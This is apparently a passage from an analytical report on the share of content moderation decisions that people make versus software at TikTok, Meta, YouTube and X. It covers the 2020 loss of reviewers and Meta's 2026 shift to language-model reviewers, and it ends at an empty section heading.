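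Across the eight social platforms, the human-reviewed share of decisions could be as high as about three-quarters or as low as 15%, depending almost entirely on what "partially automated" means. The database's automation fields don't settle this. TikTok's fully automated decisions alone make up 24% of the 630 million statements. YouTube, Snapchat and LinkedIn would add a little, but together they filed under 9% of the total. If nobody looked at the item in nine out of ten of Meta's decisions, the unreviewed share rises to 58%. This rough assumption is in line with Meta's 2023 reports, but those covered removed content, while most of Meta's statements concern accounts. If Pinterest's partially automated decisions were also copies that nobody looked at, the unreviewed share reaches 85%.

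The dates in the records offer some evidence independent of the labels. LinkedIn's restrictions fell sharply at weekends in the first 100 days and peaked in midweek, and Trujillo and colleagues found the same strong weekly pattern in its filings in late 2025. Automated systems can run every day, so the pattern fits LinkedIn's claim that people make many of its decisions. This is only weak evidence, because LinkedIn's users also post mostly on working days, and a fully automated system would then have less to remove at weekends.

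## How the human-reviewed share changed as volume grew

A platform's human-reviewed share can fall because people review less, because software does more, or for both reasons at once. If *H* is the number of decisions that people made in a period and *A* is the number that software made alone, then:

share = *H* / (*H* + *A*)

Suppose a platform starts with 100 million automated decisions (*A*) and 100 million human decisions (*H*), so the human share is 50%. In one case, *A* grows ninefold to 900 million and *H* stays at 100 million. The share drops to 10% (100/1,000), although reviewers make as many decisions as before. In the other case, the total stays at 200 million, but the platform cuts *H* to 20 million and software takes over the other 80 million decisions. The share again drops to 10% (20/200).

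These changes affect users very differently. When only *A* grows, the extra 800 million decisions may be copies of spam links that nobody would have reviewed. When *H* is cut, software decides 80 million cases that a person would have reviewed. A constant *H* can still be a problem if difficult posts also become nine times as common, because the same reviewers can then look at only a ninth of the proportion they used to.

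Real platforms usually show some of both, and the ratio *H*/*A* helps to separate them. It falls from 1 to 1/9, a factor of 9, in each example. In the example where the platform cuts *H*, human decisions fall by a factor of 5 and automated ones grow by a factor of 1.8 (5 × 1.8 = 9). On a logarithmic scale, the cut in *H* accounts for 73% of the ratio's fall (ln 5 / ln 9) and the growth in *A* for the rest.

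Companies seldom publish *H*. Subtracting automated removals from total removals gives an upper limit on the number of removals that a person examined, because the remainder includes any mixed cases.

### TikTok

TikTok has the longest usable series because it publishes, every quarter, how many videos it removed worldwide and how many of those software removed. For the first half of 2020, TikTok executives Beckerman and Han reported 104.5 million removals, and TikTok's *Rapport over de handhaving van de Communityrichtlijnen* put the automatic ones at 10.7 million. Several news outlets have reprinted the later figures. The 2023 figures come from Ada Derana's *TikTok publishes Q1 2023 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report* (2023) and CBR's *TikTok releases its Q2 2023 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*, and the 2024 figure comes from TikTok's *Bringing even more transparency to how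 we protect our platform* (2024). The sources for 2025 are ICT Frame's *TikTok Q2 2025 Enforcement Report*, Lanka Business Online's *TikTok releases Q3 2025 community guidelines enforcement report* and Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*, and those for 2026 are IT-Online and allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026).

| Period | Videos removed | Automated removals | Remainder | Remainder as share of removals |
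|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2020 | 104.5 million | 10.7 million | 93.8 million | 89.8% |
| Q1 2023 | 91.0 million | 53.5 million | 37.5 million | 41.2% |
| Q2 2023 | 106.5 million | 66.4 million | 40.0 million | 37.6% |
| Q3 2024 | over 147 million | over 80% | under 30 million | under 20% |
| Q2 2025 | 189.6 million | 164.0 million | 25.6 million | 13.5% |
| Q3 2025 | 204.5 million | 186.6 million | 17.9 million | 8.8% |
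| Q4 2025 | 175.3 million | 152.6 million | 22.7 million | 13.0% |
| Q1 2026 | 184.0 million | 178.0 million | 6.0 million | 3.3% |
| Q2 2026 | 188.3 million | 183.3 million | 5.0 million | 2.6% |

The main cause of the decline changed around the middle of 2025. Between the second quarters of 2023 and 2025, automated removals grew about two and a half times, while the remainder shrank by 36%. Growth in *A* accounts for about two-thirds of the fall in the ratio over that period. Over the following year, the total hardly changed but the remainder fell by 81%, much like the example in which the platform cuts *H* and keeps the total constant. The drop in *H* accounts for 94% of that year's change in the ratio.

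The series has several breaks. The 90% remainder for 2020 is a poor baseline for the later rows because it covers only six months and because TikTok tied its automatic removals to the pandemic and to markets such as India, Brazil and Pakistan. Removals averaged about 52 million a quarter in that half-year. Tubefilter's *TikTok Removed 82 Million Videos, 9.6 Billion Fake Likes* (2021) reports nearly 82 million in the second quarter of 2021, and IT-Online reports 85.9 million in the last quarter of 2022. Neither source gives the number of automated removals.

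The more serious doubt concerns the start of 2026, when the remainder fell by 16.7 million in one quarter. A new joint venture took over TikTok's US service on 22 January, according to TikTok's *Terms of Service Report* (2026), a filing with California's attorney general. *TikTok US shares second-quarter account enforcement data* (Hutchinson, 2026) covers figures that the US business published separately, so the worldwide totals may no longer include American videos. But the US supplied only 9.4% of removals in the first half of 2020. At that rate, it would have supplied about 16 million of the removals in late 2025, so excluding US removals could not explain the whole drop even if people had made all of them.

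TikTok may also have changed what it counts as automated. For the second quarter of 2026, allAfrica describes the automated category as "trend models and AI moderation", and TikTok told California that it was starting to use large language models to moderate content. If TikTok now counts as automated some model-assisted decisions that it previously didn't, part of the drop would come from that relabelling.

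Software was taking over some of the reviewers' work before then. According to TikTok's California filing, the number of videos moderators removed for shocking and graphic content fell 60% during 2024, as automated tools handled more of these videos.

### Facebook and Instagram

Meta's figures moved in the opposite direction. In January 2025 the company announced changes meant to allow more speech and reduce mistaken removals. It then focused enforcement on high-severity violations and illegal activity such as drug sales, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) describes a more targeted use of automated systems after these changes.

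Meta's first DSA reports, for late April to September 2023, list 46.7 million automated removals on Facebook, 94% of the total. About 3 million removals were not automated. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) lists 23.8 million removals of "organic" content (ordinary posts rather than ads or Marketplace listings) for January to June 2025. Of these, 19.3 million were automated and 4.5 million were not. The share of removals that were not automated rose from 6% to 19%.

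On Instagram, the share of removals that were not automated rose from 2% to 14%. Automated removals fell from 75.1 million to 12.3 million, according to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Instagram* (2025), while other removals rose from roughly 1.5 million to 2.0 million. On both services, the share rose mainly because automated removals fell.

The 2023 totals may have included ads and Marketplace listings. Adding Facebook's Marketplace removals and all business content removed from both services to the 2025 figure gives a total of 44.6 million, of which 25% was not automated, so the rise remains under a much wider definition. It is harder to say how much of the rise the January change caused, because the comparison spans almost two years and some of the drop in automated removals could have come earlier. The reporting periods also differ: Facebook's 2024 report covered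 Meta's figures for April to September, while the 2025 report starts in January.

The human share can rise without people watching more closely. When software stops removing a certain kind of post, most of those posts probably stay up unreviewed and drop out of the total. Meta reported that prevalence stayed fairly steady in most areas in the second quarter of 2025, but that violent and graphic content increased on Facebook, which it attributed to its changes. It also reported over 75% fewer enforcement mistakes a week in the United States. If that is a count of mistakes, removing fewer posts would account for some of the improvement.

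Spam has a large effect on Meta's share. It made up 46% of Facebook's organic removals in the first half of 2025, and software handled nearly all of it. Without spam, the part that software did not decide rises from 19% to 34%. On Instagram it rises from 14% to 26%. The automated share varies widely between the other rules:

| Rule | Facebook, automated share of removals | Instagram, automated share of removals |
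|---|---|---|
| Spam | 99.4% | 99.6% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 93.6% | 91.9% |
| Hateful conduct | 49.1% | 88.8% |
| Bullying and harassment | 14.7% | 59.5% |
| Violence and incitement | 11.1% | 60.6% |

As in the EU database, software makes the largest share of removals in the categories that depend least on context. But context can't explain why software made 61% of the removals for violence and incitement on Instagram and only 11% on Facebook, since the two services belong to the same company and use the same headings. Instagram may get more near-copies of known posts, or Meta may trust its classifiers more there.

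Removals are also a small part of Meta's moderation. In the same half-year, Facebook closed 108.7 million accounts, 97% of them automatically, and software imposed all of its restrictions on earning money from content. Software decided 90.5% of the roughly 154 million restrictions that the report lists for Facebook alone. Yet Meta reported that it manually reviewed all Article 16 notices except duplicates, which received the same decision as the original.

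In the common-template report for the second half of 2025, Facebook's own-initiative total for breaches of its terms was 171.8 million. The closer match from the previous half-year is the 154 million, which makes the increase about 12%. Comparing the total with the 23.8 million organic removals instead would suggest a sevenfold rise.

### YouTube and X

YouTube has published removal figures for years, but its quarterly figures sort videos by who or what first flagged them. This measures detection, so neither *H* nor *A* can be calculated from these figures. YouTube (2023) reported removing over 5.6 million videos in the last quarter of 2022. Its DSA report for the second half of 2025, which covers only the EU, lists 30 million own-initiative measures excluding those on ads, and another 48 million on ads. The totals differ mostly because the quarterly figure counts only videos.

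The older series also has breaks. In June 2020 YouTube replaced its chart of automatically flagged videos and stopped counting appeals against age limits and other non-removals. It made misinformation a separate category starting with the April–June 2022 period. In March 2023 it corrected a bug that had undercounted removals of live chat comments, but only for data from October 2022. These changes do not help show whether YouTube's reviewers decide more or fewer cases than they used to.

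X's 2023 report listed about 2 million actions, mostly on accounts, and its percentages imply that roughly 550,000 were not automated. Its report for the second half of 2025 lists 20.9 million own-initiative actions. If reviewers had still made 550,000 decisions, the human share would have fallen from 27% to under 3% without any cut in their work. But the two reports may count different things, and X has also reduced its staff, so the data don't show whether reviewers made fewer decisions or only automated actions grew.

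### Reviewers and languages

TikTok's reported number of EU moderators fell by 41% between the first half of 2024 and the first half of 2026, with most of the drop in 2025. Kroet (2024), in *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight*, reported 6,287 moderators for the last quarter of 2023 and 6,354 for the first half of 2024. Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok’s latest EU report reveals content removals and user growth* put the number at 5,807 by December 2024. Social Media Today reported 3,738 for the first half of 2026, 64 more than in the second half of 2025. Some of the drop could be due to a change of unit, since the common reporting templates that took effect in July 2025 require full-time equivalents.

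Human removals fell much further than staff numbers. In the first half of 2026, TikTok removed about 104 million items in the EU, 94.1% of them without human review. That leaves about 6.1 million for 3,738 moderators, or around 13 each per working day. At one minute per item, those removals would take a moderator about 13 minutes a day, so most of the job must be something else.

According to TikTok's California filing, moderators check videos that software flagged but could not decide on, videos that are becoming popular, and appeals. Many of these checks leave the video up, so they don't appear in the removal figures. The fall to 2.6% worldwide therefore probably overstates how much human review has declined.

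TikTok says it is automating moderation to make it faster and more consistent and to spare moderators from distressing material. It told California that language models could be more precise than human moderators, and that people could then concentrate on misinformation, hate speech and harassment, where context matters more. These reasons support using software but don't explain the size of the staff cut. Saving money is another obvious motive, but TikTok announced no overall cut in safety spending. In December 2024 it put that year's spending at over $2 billion and promised to spend at least as much the next year.

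X began cutting moderators earlier. In a May 2024 request for information, the European Commission noted that X had reduced its moderation team by almost 20% between its October 2023 and March 2024 reports. X's coverage had also dropped from 11 EU languages to seven.

Few reviewers read the smaller languages, which the totals don't show. In the first half of 2025, Meta counted 3,045 reviewers for Spanish and 2,154 for Portuguese, about two-thirds of its 7,932 language reviewers for EU content. Both languages have large audiences outside Europe, and Meta's teams for them work globally. For Facebook and Instagram together, Meta had three reviewers for Estonian, three for Latvian, one for Maltese and none for Irish. Three people working 40 hours a week can cover at most 120 of the week's 168 hours, and only if they take no holidays and work one at a time, with nobody else available for a second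 urgent case.

TikTok had no dedicated Maltese or Irish moderators in 2024 either. According to Kroet, it reduced its English, French and German teams that year and added moderators not assigned to a language. The *Overview of the Latest DSA Transparency Reports from VLOPs* by INACH, a network of groups that work against online hate, found limited capacity in smaller languages across the reports of Meta, TikTok, X and YouTube.

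Meta also had about 4,600 "language-agnostic" reviewers worldwide for material such as nudity that usually needs no translation, but they are of little help with text that does, such as a threat written in Latvian. Meta has since cut its EU moderation staff from about 7,700 in March 2026 to about 5,900 (Shopifreaks, 2026), while moving more of the work to AI.

Worldwide staff figures are even harder to interpret. Meta puts its safety and security team at around 40,000, and TikTok's *Community Guidelines Enforcement Report* mentions more than 40,000 trust and safety professionals, but both figures include people who don't review posts.

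### What made the volume grow

More uploads were probably the main cause of the rise in TikTok's removals until 2025. Removals rose from 49 million in the second half of 2019 to 104 million in the first half of 2020, which Engadget's *TikTok removed more than 104 million videos* attributed partly to user growth. They rose by 78% between the second quarter of 2023 and the second quarter of 2025 but made up about 0.7% of uploads in both quarters, so uploads must have grown at a similar rate, allowing for rounding.

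Removals then stopped rising with uploads. TikTok users published 42.2 billion videos in the second quarter of 2026, up from roughly 27 billion a year earlier, but removals stayed at just under 190 million. Users may have broken the rules less often, or TikTok may have missed more violations. The removal counts are consistent with either explanation. The sharpest fall in TikTok's human share came while removals were flat, so a rise in removals cannot have caused it.

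Broader content rules may explain some short-term increases in removals. TikTok's removals rose by 17% from the first quarter of 2023 to the second, while the removal rate went from about 0.6% to 0.7% of uploads, which suggests that uploads hardly changed. IT-Online linked the increase to revisions of TikTok's guidelines from April that year. The timing fits, but better detection or a surge in rule-breaking videos would produce the same figures.

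TikTok's removals of fake accounts also grew quickly, from 77 million in the second quarter of 2025 to 119 million in the third and 148 million in the fourth. These do not count as video removals, so they did not directly affect the series in the table, but they would lower the human share in any total that combines accounts and posts.

There is little direct evidence of how much AI-generated content adds to the volume. In Kenya, TikTok removed nearly 11,000 videos under its rule on edited and AI-generated media in the second quarter of 2026, about 1.5% of its removals there. That figure covers only one country and one rule. An AI-generated scam or sexual image may be counted under fraud or nudity instead, so AI could be adding a good deal to the volume without being counted separately.

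The largest jump in reported removals came from counting more kinds of content. In the European Union, TikTok reported about 27.8 million removals for the first half of 2025. For the second half it reported 112 million, because it included comments for the first time, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*. Its EU audience grew by about 5% over the same period. Comments are short, numerous and take little computation to screen, so including them probably lowered the human share as well. The 104 million removals for the first half of 2026 are comparable with the 112 million, but not with earlier figures.

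## What happened when reviewers were sent home in 2020

In March 2020, COVID-19 closed moderators' offices, and the largest platforms lost much of their human review within weeks. The timing had nothing to do with the quality of their classifiers or with what users were posting, so the months that followed are a messy natural experiment on what reviewers had been contributing. This is hard to tell from the more recent changes at TikTok and Meta, which the companies chose to make, perhaps because their software had improved.

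On 16 March, YouTube announced that software would start removing some videos without human review. Until then, software had flagged suspect videos and reviewers had judged them. Facebook also sent its reviewers home in mid-March and at first relied on a smaller number of full-time employees. By 12 May most reviewers could work from home, according to a press call transcript from Facebook (2020).

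With fewer reviewers, the platforms had to decide what to do with uncertain cases. In the earlier example, software removes videos that score above 0.95 and sends those between 0.60 and 0.95 to reviewers. Suppose 1,000 videos a day fall into that middle band and 400 of them break the rules. Reviewers who make no mistakes remove the 400 and clear the other 600. Without reviewers, a platform using the same classifier can remove the whole band, including 600 videos that break no rules, or leave it all up and miss 400 violations.

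### YouTube's wider net

YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) describes much the same choice. The company could limit enforcement to what its remaining reviewers could handle, which would keep accuracy high but leave more harmful videos up. Or it could let software "cast a wider net" and accept that some harmless videos would come down. It chose the second option, saying responsibility was its top priority.

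The figures for the last quarter of 2019 come from Android Central's *YouTube removed nearly 6 million videos for violations in a three-month period*. For the next two quarters, Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* gives removals and reinstatements, and MyJoyOnline (2020) gives the exact number of appeals. The last row, for a much later quarter, comes from Google's *Transparency Report* as displayed in March 2025.

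| Quarter | Removals | Appeals | Reinstatements | Reinstatements per 1,000 removals | Reinstatements per 100 appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2019 | 5.89 million | 108,779 | 23,471 | 4.0 | 21.6 |
| Q1 2020 | 6.1 million | 165,941 | about 41,000 | 6.7 | 24.7 |
| Q2 2020 | 11.4 million | 325,439 | about 161,000 | 14.1 | 49.5 |
| Later quarter | 9.46 million | 482,453 | 72,301 | 7.6 | 15.0 |

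Between the first and second quarters of 2020, removals rose by 87% and reinstatements almost quadrupled. The last 16 days of the first quarter came after the announcement, so that quarter is only partly a "before" period. The 2019 row falls entirely before the announcement, but YouTube later corrected that quarter's reinstatement count, which had included some videos that were still down. Videos reinstated in one quarter may also have been removed in the previous one.

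The second quarter had about 5.3 million more removals than the first, 159,000 more appeals and 120,000 more reinstatements. If the other 6.1 million removals were appealed and reinstated at the same rates as in the first quarter, three-quarters of the additional appeals succeeded. Those rates probably changed, because software was also deciding many of these cases that reviewers would once have checked. Still, the extra removals seem to have been much less accurate than the usual ones.

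The 161,000 reinstatements are a poor estimate of how many mistakes YouTube made, because users appealed fewer than 3% of removals. YouTube also withheld strikes, the penalties that count against a channel, from most videos it removed without review, so their owners had less reason to appeal. Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020) reports that 42% of the removed videos had no views, while YouTube's chief product officer, Neal Mohan, put the figure at over half, according to Input's *YouTube's AI moderators flag far more videos than humans do*.

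YouTube said that its reviewers normally clear "millions" of machine-flagged videos every quarter, which is a better clue to how many videos it may have removed by mistake. If two million of those had been removed instead, the mistakes would outnumber the reinstatements by about twelve to one. The true number depends on how far YouTube lowered its thresholds, which it did not publish.

It lowered them most for violent extremism and child safety, where it said it had accepted less accuracy and removals more than tripled. Child safety became the largest category, with 3.8 million removals, including dares and challenges that users had posted innocently but that might endanger children. If removals for child safety alone also tripled, they account for nearly half of the total increase.

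Little of this shows in the detection figures. Software first flagged about 90% of the videos YouTube removed in late 2019 and 95% in the second quarter of 2020.

The software removed videos in record numbers, but it was evidently slow to catch some false claims about the virus. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Covid-related misinformation on YouTube* (2020) identified 8,105 videos that YouTube eventually removed for such claims. Among those with known dates, removal took 41 days on average. The study covers October 2019 to June 2020, which includes months before reviewers were sent home, so the delay can't be attributed to their absence.

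### Self-harm and child exploitation on Facebook and Instagram

Facebook's figures moved in both directions. The table shows how many pieces of content it acted on, including by removing them or adding warning screens. The early figures come from Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report August 2020* (2020) and Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury* (2020). Guy Rosen, then Facebook's vice president of integrity, reported the later ones in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* (2020) and *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Fourth Quarter 2020* (2021).

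| Category | Q1 2020 | Q2 2020 | Q3 2020 | Q4 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-injury, Facebook | 1.7 million | 0.91 million | 1.3 million | 2.5 million |
| Suicide and self-injury, Instagram | 1.3 million | 0.28 million | 1.3 million | 3.4 million |
| Hate speech, Facebook | 9.6 million | 22.5 million | 22.1 million | 26.9 million |
| Hate speech, Instagram | 0.8 million | 3.3 million | 6.5 million | 6.6 million |

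Action on self-harm content fell by 46% on Facebook and 79% on Instagram in the second quarter. Instagram's action on child nudity and sexual exploitation also fell, from about 1.0 million pieces of content to 0.48 million, before returning to 1.0 million in the third quarter. Facebook's action in the same category rose from 8.6 million pieces to 9.5 million, so the loss of reviewers did not affect both platforms in the same way.

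In *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020*, Rosen (2020) attributed the declines to having fewer reviewers. Facebook relied heavily on people to judge this material, and their decisions also improved the software that finds identical and near-identical copies, so one missed review could leave many copies up. Self-harm was among the topics that the remaining reviewers were supposed to handle first, but Rosen told reporters in November that the company could not send its most graphic material to outsourced reviewers at home.

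Part of the decline came from posts that Facebook had moderated but put in the wrong category. According to Meta's *Corrections and adjustments* (2024), Facebook had acted on some self-harm content under its rule on violent and graphic material, and moved it to the right category after regaining some manual review capacity in September.

Most of the drop on Facebook also came too early to blame on the pandemic. Facebook acted on 5 million pieces of self-harm content in the last quarter of 2019 but only 1.7 million in the first quarter of 2020. At the previous quarter's pace, it would have acted on about 4 million by mid-March alone. Instagram offers stronger evidence that the loss of reviewers reduced enforcement, since its figure had been rising until they left.

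It is unclear how much more self-harm content users saw as a result, because Facebook had stopped labelling samples so that its remaining staff could concentrate on removals. It could not calculate prevalence for nudity or graphic violence that quarter. For self-harm it gave only an upper limit of 0.05% of views, and prevalence could have risen severalfold without exceeding that limit.

Facebook also cut back on appeals, because it put first reviews of severe reports ahead of second reviews of other decisions. It warned users that it might not look at every report they sent. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, found that the company had reported no appeals on Instagram for the second quarter and very few on Facebook. Users could still say that they disagreed with a decision. Facebook reviewed many of these responses but left them out of its appeal figures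 until 2022.

In the first quarter, Instagram restored 690 posts it had removed as terrorist content. In the second it restored 70, though removals fell only from about 440,000 to a little under 390,000. Judged by restorations, its error rate would seem to have fallen almost ninefold. YouTube kept its appeals open, and its reinstatements rose.

Facebook restored 533,000 posts that quarter that it had removed as terrorist content, about 6% of its 8.7 million actions against such content. EFF argues that the difference between Facebook and Instagram shows the value of appeals, but appeals cannot explain it because Facebook restored those posts without one. Facebook may have found a large batch of errors itself, or acted on users' disagreement with its decisions.

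### Other changes in the same months

People were also using YouTube more. In *Letter from Susan*, her annual letter as YouTube's chief executive, Wojcicki (2021) reported that watch time rose 25% in the first quarter of 2020 and daily livestreams rose 45% in the first half of the year. Neither figure measures rule-breaking uploads. But even if those had grown 45% in one quarter, removals would have reached only about 8.8 million, well short of the actual 11.4 million. More uploads also wouldn't explain why appeals succeeded twice as often.

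New rules on health claims explain even less. YouTube removed just over half a million videos under its COVID-19 misinformation rules between February 2020 and January 2021. Even if it had removed them all in the second quarter, they would make up less than a tenth of the increase.

The changed thresholds are a bigger problem for interpreting the results, because YouTube lowered its threshold for removal at the same time as it took reviewers out of many decisions. The reinstatement rate reflects both changes. Google's *Actions to reduce the need for people to come into our offices* says the company had deliberately configured its systems to identify content that "may violate" its policies. Those systems were built to find candidates for review. With a much higher threshold, the same classifiers would have removed fewer harmless videos and missed more harmful ones.

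On Facebook, the jump in action against hate speech probably had little to do with the absence of reviewers. Rosen attributed it to better detection in English and to automation that the company had extended to languages such as Spanish, Arabic and Burmese. The company had begun extending it before the second quarter.

### When the reviewers came back

YouTube partly reversed course in September 2020, when Mohan told the *Financial Times* that it was bringing back more human reviewers (Tubefilter, 2020). He conceded that machines could not be as precise as people. He wanted software to flag videos and people to make the more nuanced decisions, especially on hate speech, harassment and medical misinformation. By the third quarter of 2022, removals had fallen to 5.6 million, slightly below the level before the pandemic (Google, 2022). So much else could have changed in two years that the drop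 is weak evidence of what effect the reviewers' return had.

Facebook's reviewers returned more slowly. Most were still working from home in November 2020, when about 200 contract moderators signed a petition for safer conditions as the company called some back to the office, according to Manila Bulletin's *Facebook reports progress on curbing hateful abusive content* (2020). Rosen said Facebook acted on more self-harm content in the fourth quarter because it had more reviewer capacity.

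That recovery coincided with the reviewers' return, which strengthens the case that their absence had caused the fall but does not prove it. Facebook also broadened its rule on graphic self-harm content in the third quarter, and by the fourth quarter Instagram was acting on 2.6 times as much as before the reviewers left. Restored staffing alone is unlikely to explain a figure so far above the original level.

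Some of the automation stayed. Action on hate speech did not return to its early 2020 level that year. EFF had urged companies to make the shift temporary, but six years later, *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, by EFF staff members York and McSherry (2026), describes the change as lasting. YouTube has since passed its 2020 record, with 12.1 million removals in the third quarter of 2025, according to The Business Standard's *Countries with the highest YouTube video removals*. Software flagged 98% of them first.

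### How far the results apply to the models of 2026

The 2020 error rates are not a reliable estimate for current models. A language model that can read a platform's written rules and a video's caption should leave fewer cases in the uncertain band than a 2020 classifier did. Companies have also had years to adjust their thresholds, compared with days in 2020. In the later YouTube quarter in the table, only 15% of appeals succeeded even though removals were far above their 2019 level. This is only weak evidence of improvement, because reversal rates depend on who appeals as well as on accuracy.

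A better model leaves fewer uncertain cases, but if nobody is available to review them, the platform still has to choose between removing harmless posts and leaving harmful ones up. The 2020 figures also suggest that losing reviewers will do the most damage where people had been confirming new material for software to copy.

Facebook lost its prevalence figures and appeals because both depended on the same reviewers as ordinary moderation. A platform could now continue producing the figures by having a language model label the samples used to estimate prevalence, and the model could also handle the first round of appeals. But if that model made some of the same mistakes as the one removing content, the figures would not show those mistakes.

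The experiment was also too short to show how well the classifiers would have kept up with new slang, hoaxes and ways of evading detection after several years with few new human labels. Both companies used reviewers' decisions to train their software, and many reviewers were working again within months.

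## When a language model takes the reviewer's place

In 2020, platforms that lost their reviewers could either remove doubtful posts or leave them up. Platforms can now also use large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text and can follow written instructions, to judge the doubtful posts.

The classifiers described earlier act before the review queue and leave uncertain posts, those scoring between the two thresholds, to people. A platform can improve its classifiers and still need reviewers for these posts. A language model can take over this review as well. Suppose 1,000 videos a day score between 0.60 and 0.95. If a model decides 900 of them and reviewers see the other 100, people make 90% fewer decisions, even though the thresholds and what users post haven't changed.

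### From a written rule to a verdict

To have a model judge the video of the street beating, staff first put the platform's policy into the prompt, the text that the model receives with each case. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) counted about 3,000 words of moderation policy at the social network Bluesky, 10,600 at TikTok and 26,300 at Meta. They tested prompts with up to three parts: the labels a model can choose from, the reasons behind the rules, and detailed instructions with exceptions. An exception for users who condemn violence would belong in the third part. Adding the detailed instructions roughly halved the share of posts that models flagged, which brought the models closer to human judgements.

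Software then turns the video into something the model can process. In *AI vs. Human Moderators*, Levi, Levi and colleagues (2025) used key frames and a transcript from the first minute of each video, plus its title, description and thumbnail. A model given only these would miss anything that happens after that minute.

The model can choose one of the policy's labels or answer a series of narrow questions. Levi and colleagues asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether a video featured alcohol, and combined the answers using fixed logical rules. For the beating video, the model might answer that someone is injured and that the user does not praise the attackers, and those answers could lead to a warning label.

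The platform also needs a way to send uncertain cases to a person. It can ask the model for a confidence score, run the same case several times or compare two models, and refer any case where the score is low or the answers differ. This fails when the model is confident and wrong. If 3% of the 900 confident verdicts are mistakes, the platform makes 27 errors a day that no reviewer sees, and reviewing the 100 videos in the human queue does not reveal them.

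Staff can change a rule by editing the prompt, whereas a classifier usually needs new labelled examples. They can also show the model past decisions instead of the rules. Majumdar and colleagues found that the best version of this method worked about as well as giving the model the rules, but took roughly three times as much time and money with commercial models.

### How Meta replaced its reviewers

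Meta's shift to language models began with posts that it left up. In May 2025, Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) described early tests in which language models did better than people in some policy areas. The company was already using models to remove posts from review queues when the models classified them with high confidence as breaking no rule. The EU database has no record of these decisions because it covers only restrictions.

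In December 2025, Meta reported a test in which language models beat both its existing automation and its human reviewers at detecting accounts that impersonated celebrities. The company said it would move to the new models over the next few years and use less human review in areas that were easy to automate.

In a fuller announcement on 19 March 2026, Meta (2026) said it would rely less on outside vendors for content enforcement. These vendors include Accenture, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Meta's new AI systems would cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before. People would still make the most complex and consequential decisions, including those on appeals against disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta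 promised to phase in the systems, comparing each model with its most experienced reviewers and putting it in charge only after it had consistently beaten the existing systems in every test.

Language models replaced human reviewers faster than "the next few years" suggested. On 25 June 2026 the *Financial Times*, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that the models had replaced about 50% of human review requests. Meta planned further cuts by the end of the year, exceeding 90% for some types of content. Summaries of the story disagree on when the first 50% was replaced. 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), on a Chinese news site, dates the replacement to 2026, but The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* dates it to 2025. If The Decoder is right, models were handling half of the requests before Meta announced its phased rollout.

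The newspaper's sources expected savings of billions of dollars a year. Meta denied that cost was the main motive and cited better quality. According to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), the company had been using Google's Gemini, trained on reviewers' past decisions, and had told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark.

### What the 50% and 90% measure

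Some headlines changed the meaning of these figures. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, also predicted that AI would soon make virtually all content decisions. EMARKETER's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation processes with AI* limited the figure to certain types of content but applied it to "content review employees".

The reported figures describe requests for review, meaning cases that would otherwise have gone to a person. The 90% applies only to some types of content. If those types made up 40% of requests, and models answered 90% of those and still answered 50% of the rest, models would answer 66% of all requests (0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 50%).

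Staff numbers need not fall at the same rate either, because the cases left for people are probably harder and take longer. Meta's EU moderation staff, for example, fell by 23% during 2026. Meta cut about 10% of its total workforce that spring, or some 8,000 jobs, according to The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026), but this company-wide figure is weak evidence of how reviewer numbers changed, since many reviewers work for contractors.

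Hutchinson's prediction about content decisions may still turn out nearly right, but mostly because of older software. In the EU, automation already decided 90.5% of Facebook's restrictions in the first half of 2025. If language models took half of the rest, the automated share would rise to about 95%. That is a rise of about five points as a share of all restrictions, but a 50% cut in the restrictions that people decide.

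### Meta's test results

In Meta's early tests on adult sexual solicitation, its AI systems caught twice as much rule-breaking content as its review teams did, with a mistake rate more than 60% lower. For example, if reviewers removed 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly, twice as many correct removals would be 1,800. If 4% of the AI systems' removals were wrong instead of 10%, they would remove 1,875 posts in total and make 75 mistakes, 25 fewer than the reviewers. That would be a large improvement, but for only one kind of content.

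Meta says its models make 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and find 10% more violations. An average can hide large differences between rules or languages. Suppose human reviewers made 100 mistakes in each of two categories, while the model made 40 in one and 134 in the other. The model's total of 174 would be 13% lower, but users affected by the second category would face about a third more mistakes.

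Meta's announcements omit the sample sizes, the error rates behind these percentages, the results by language, and how the company settled disagreements between its model and its experienced reviewers. The co-chairs of the Oversight Board, a body that Meta created to review its moderation, urged the company to publish its test results. Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, welcomed the possible gains, including better moderation in smaller languages, but wanted evidence of how the models perform across cultures and in conflict zones.

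It is also unclear which model the averages describe. Meta gave the same 13% and 10% in June, July and November 2026, although it was changing models during that time. In November it attributed the figures to its "latest tests". Those tests may have produced the same results as earlier ones, or Meta may have repeated an old result.

Some evidence comes from live use. Meta credited language models with reducing the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% of views in the last quarter of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. The reported fall is around 30%, but part of it could come from a change in measurement, because Meta had also begun using AI to help measure prevalence.

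### Employees' accounts and wrongful bans

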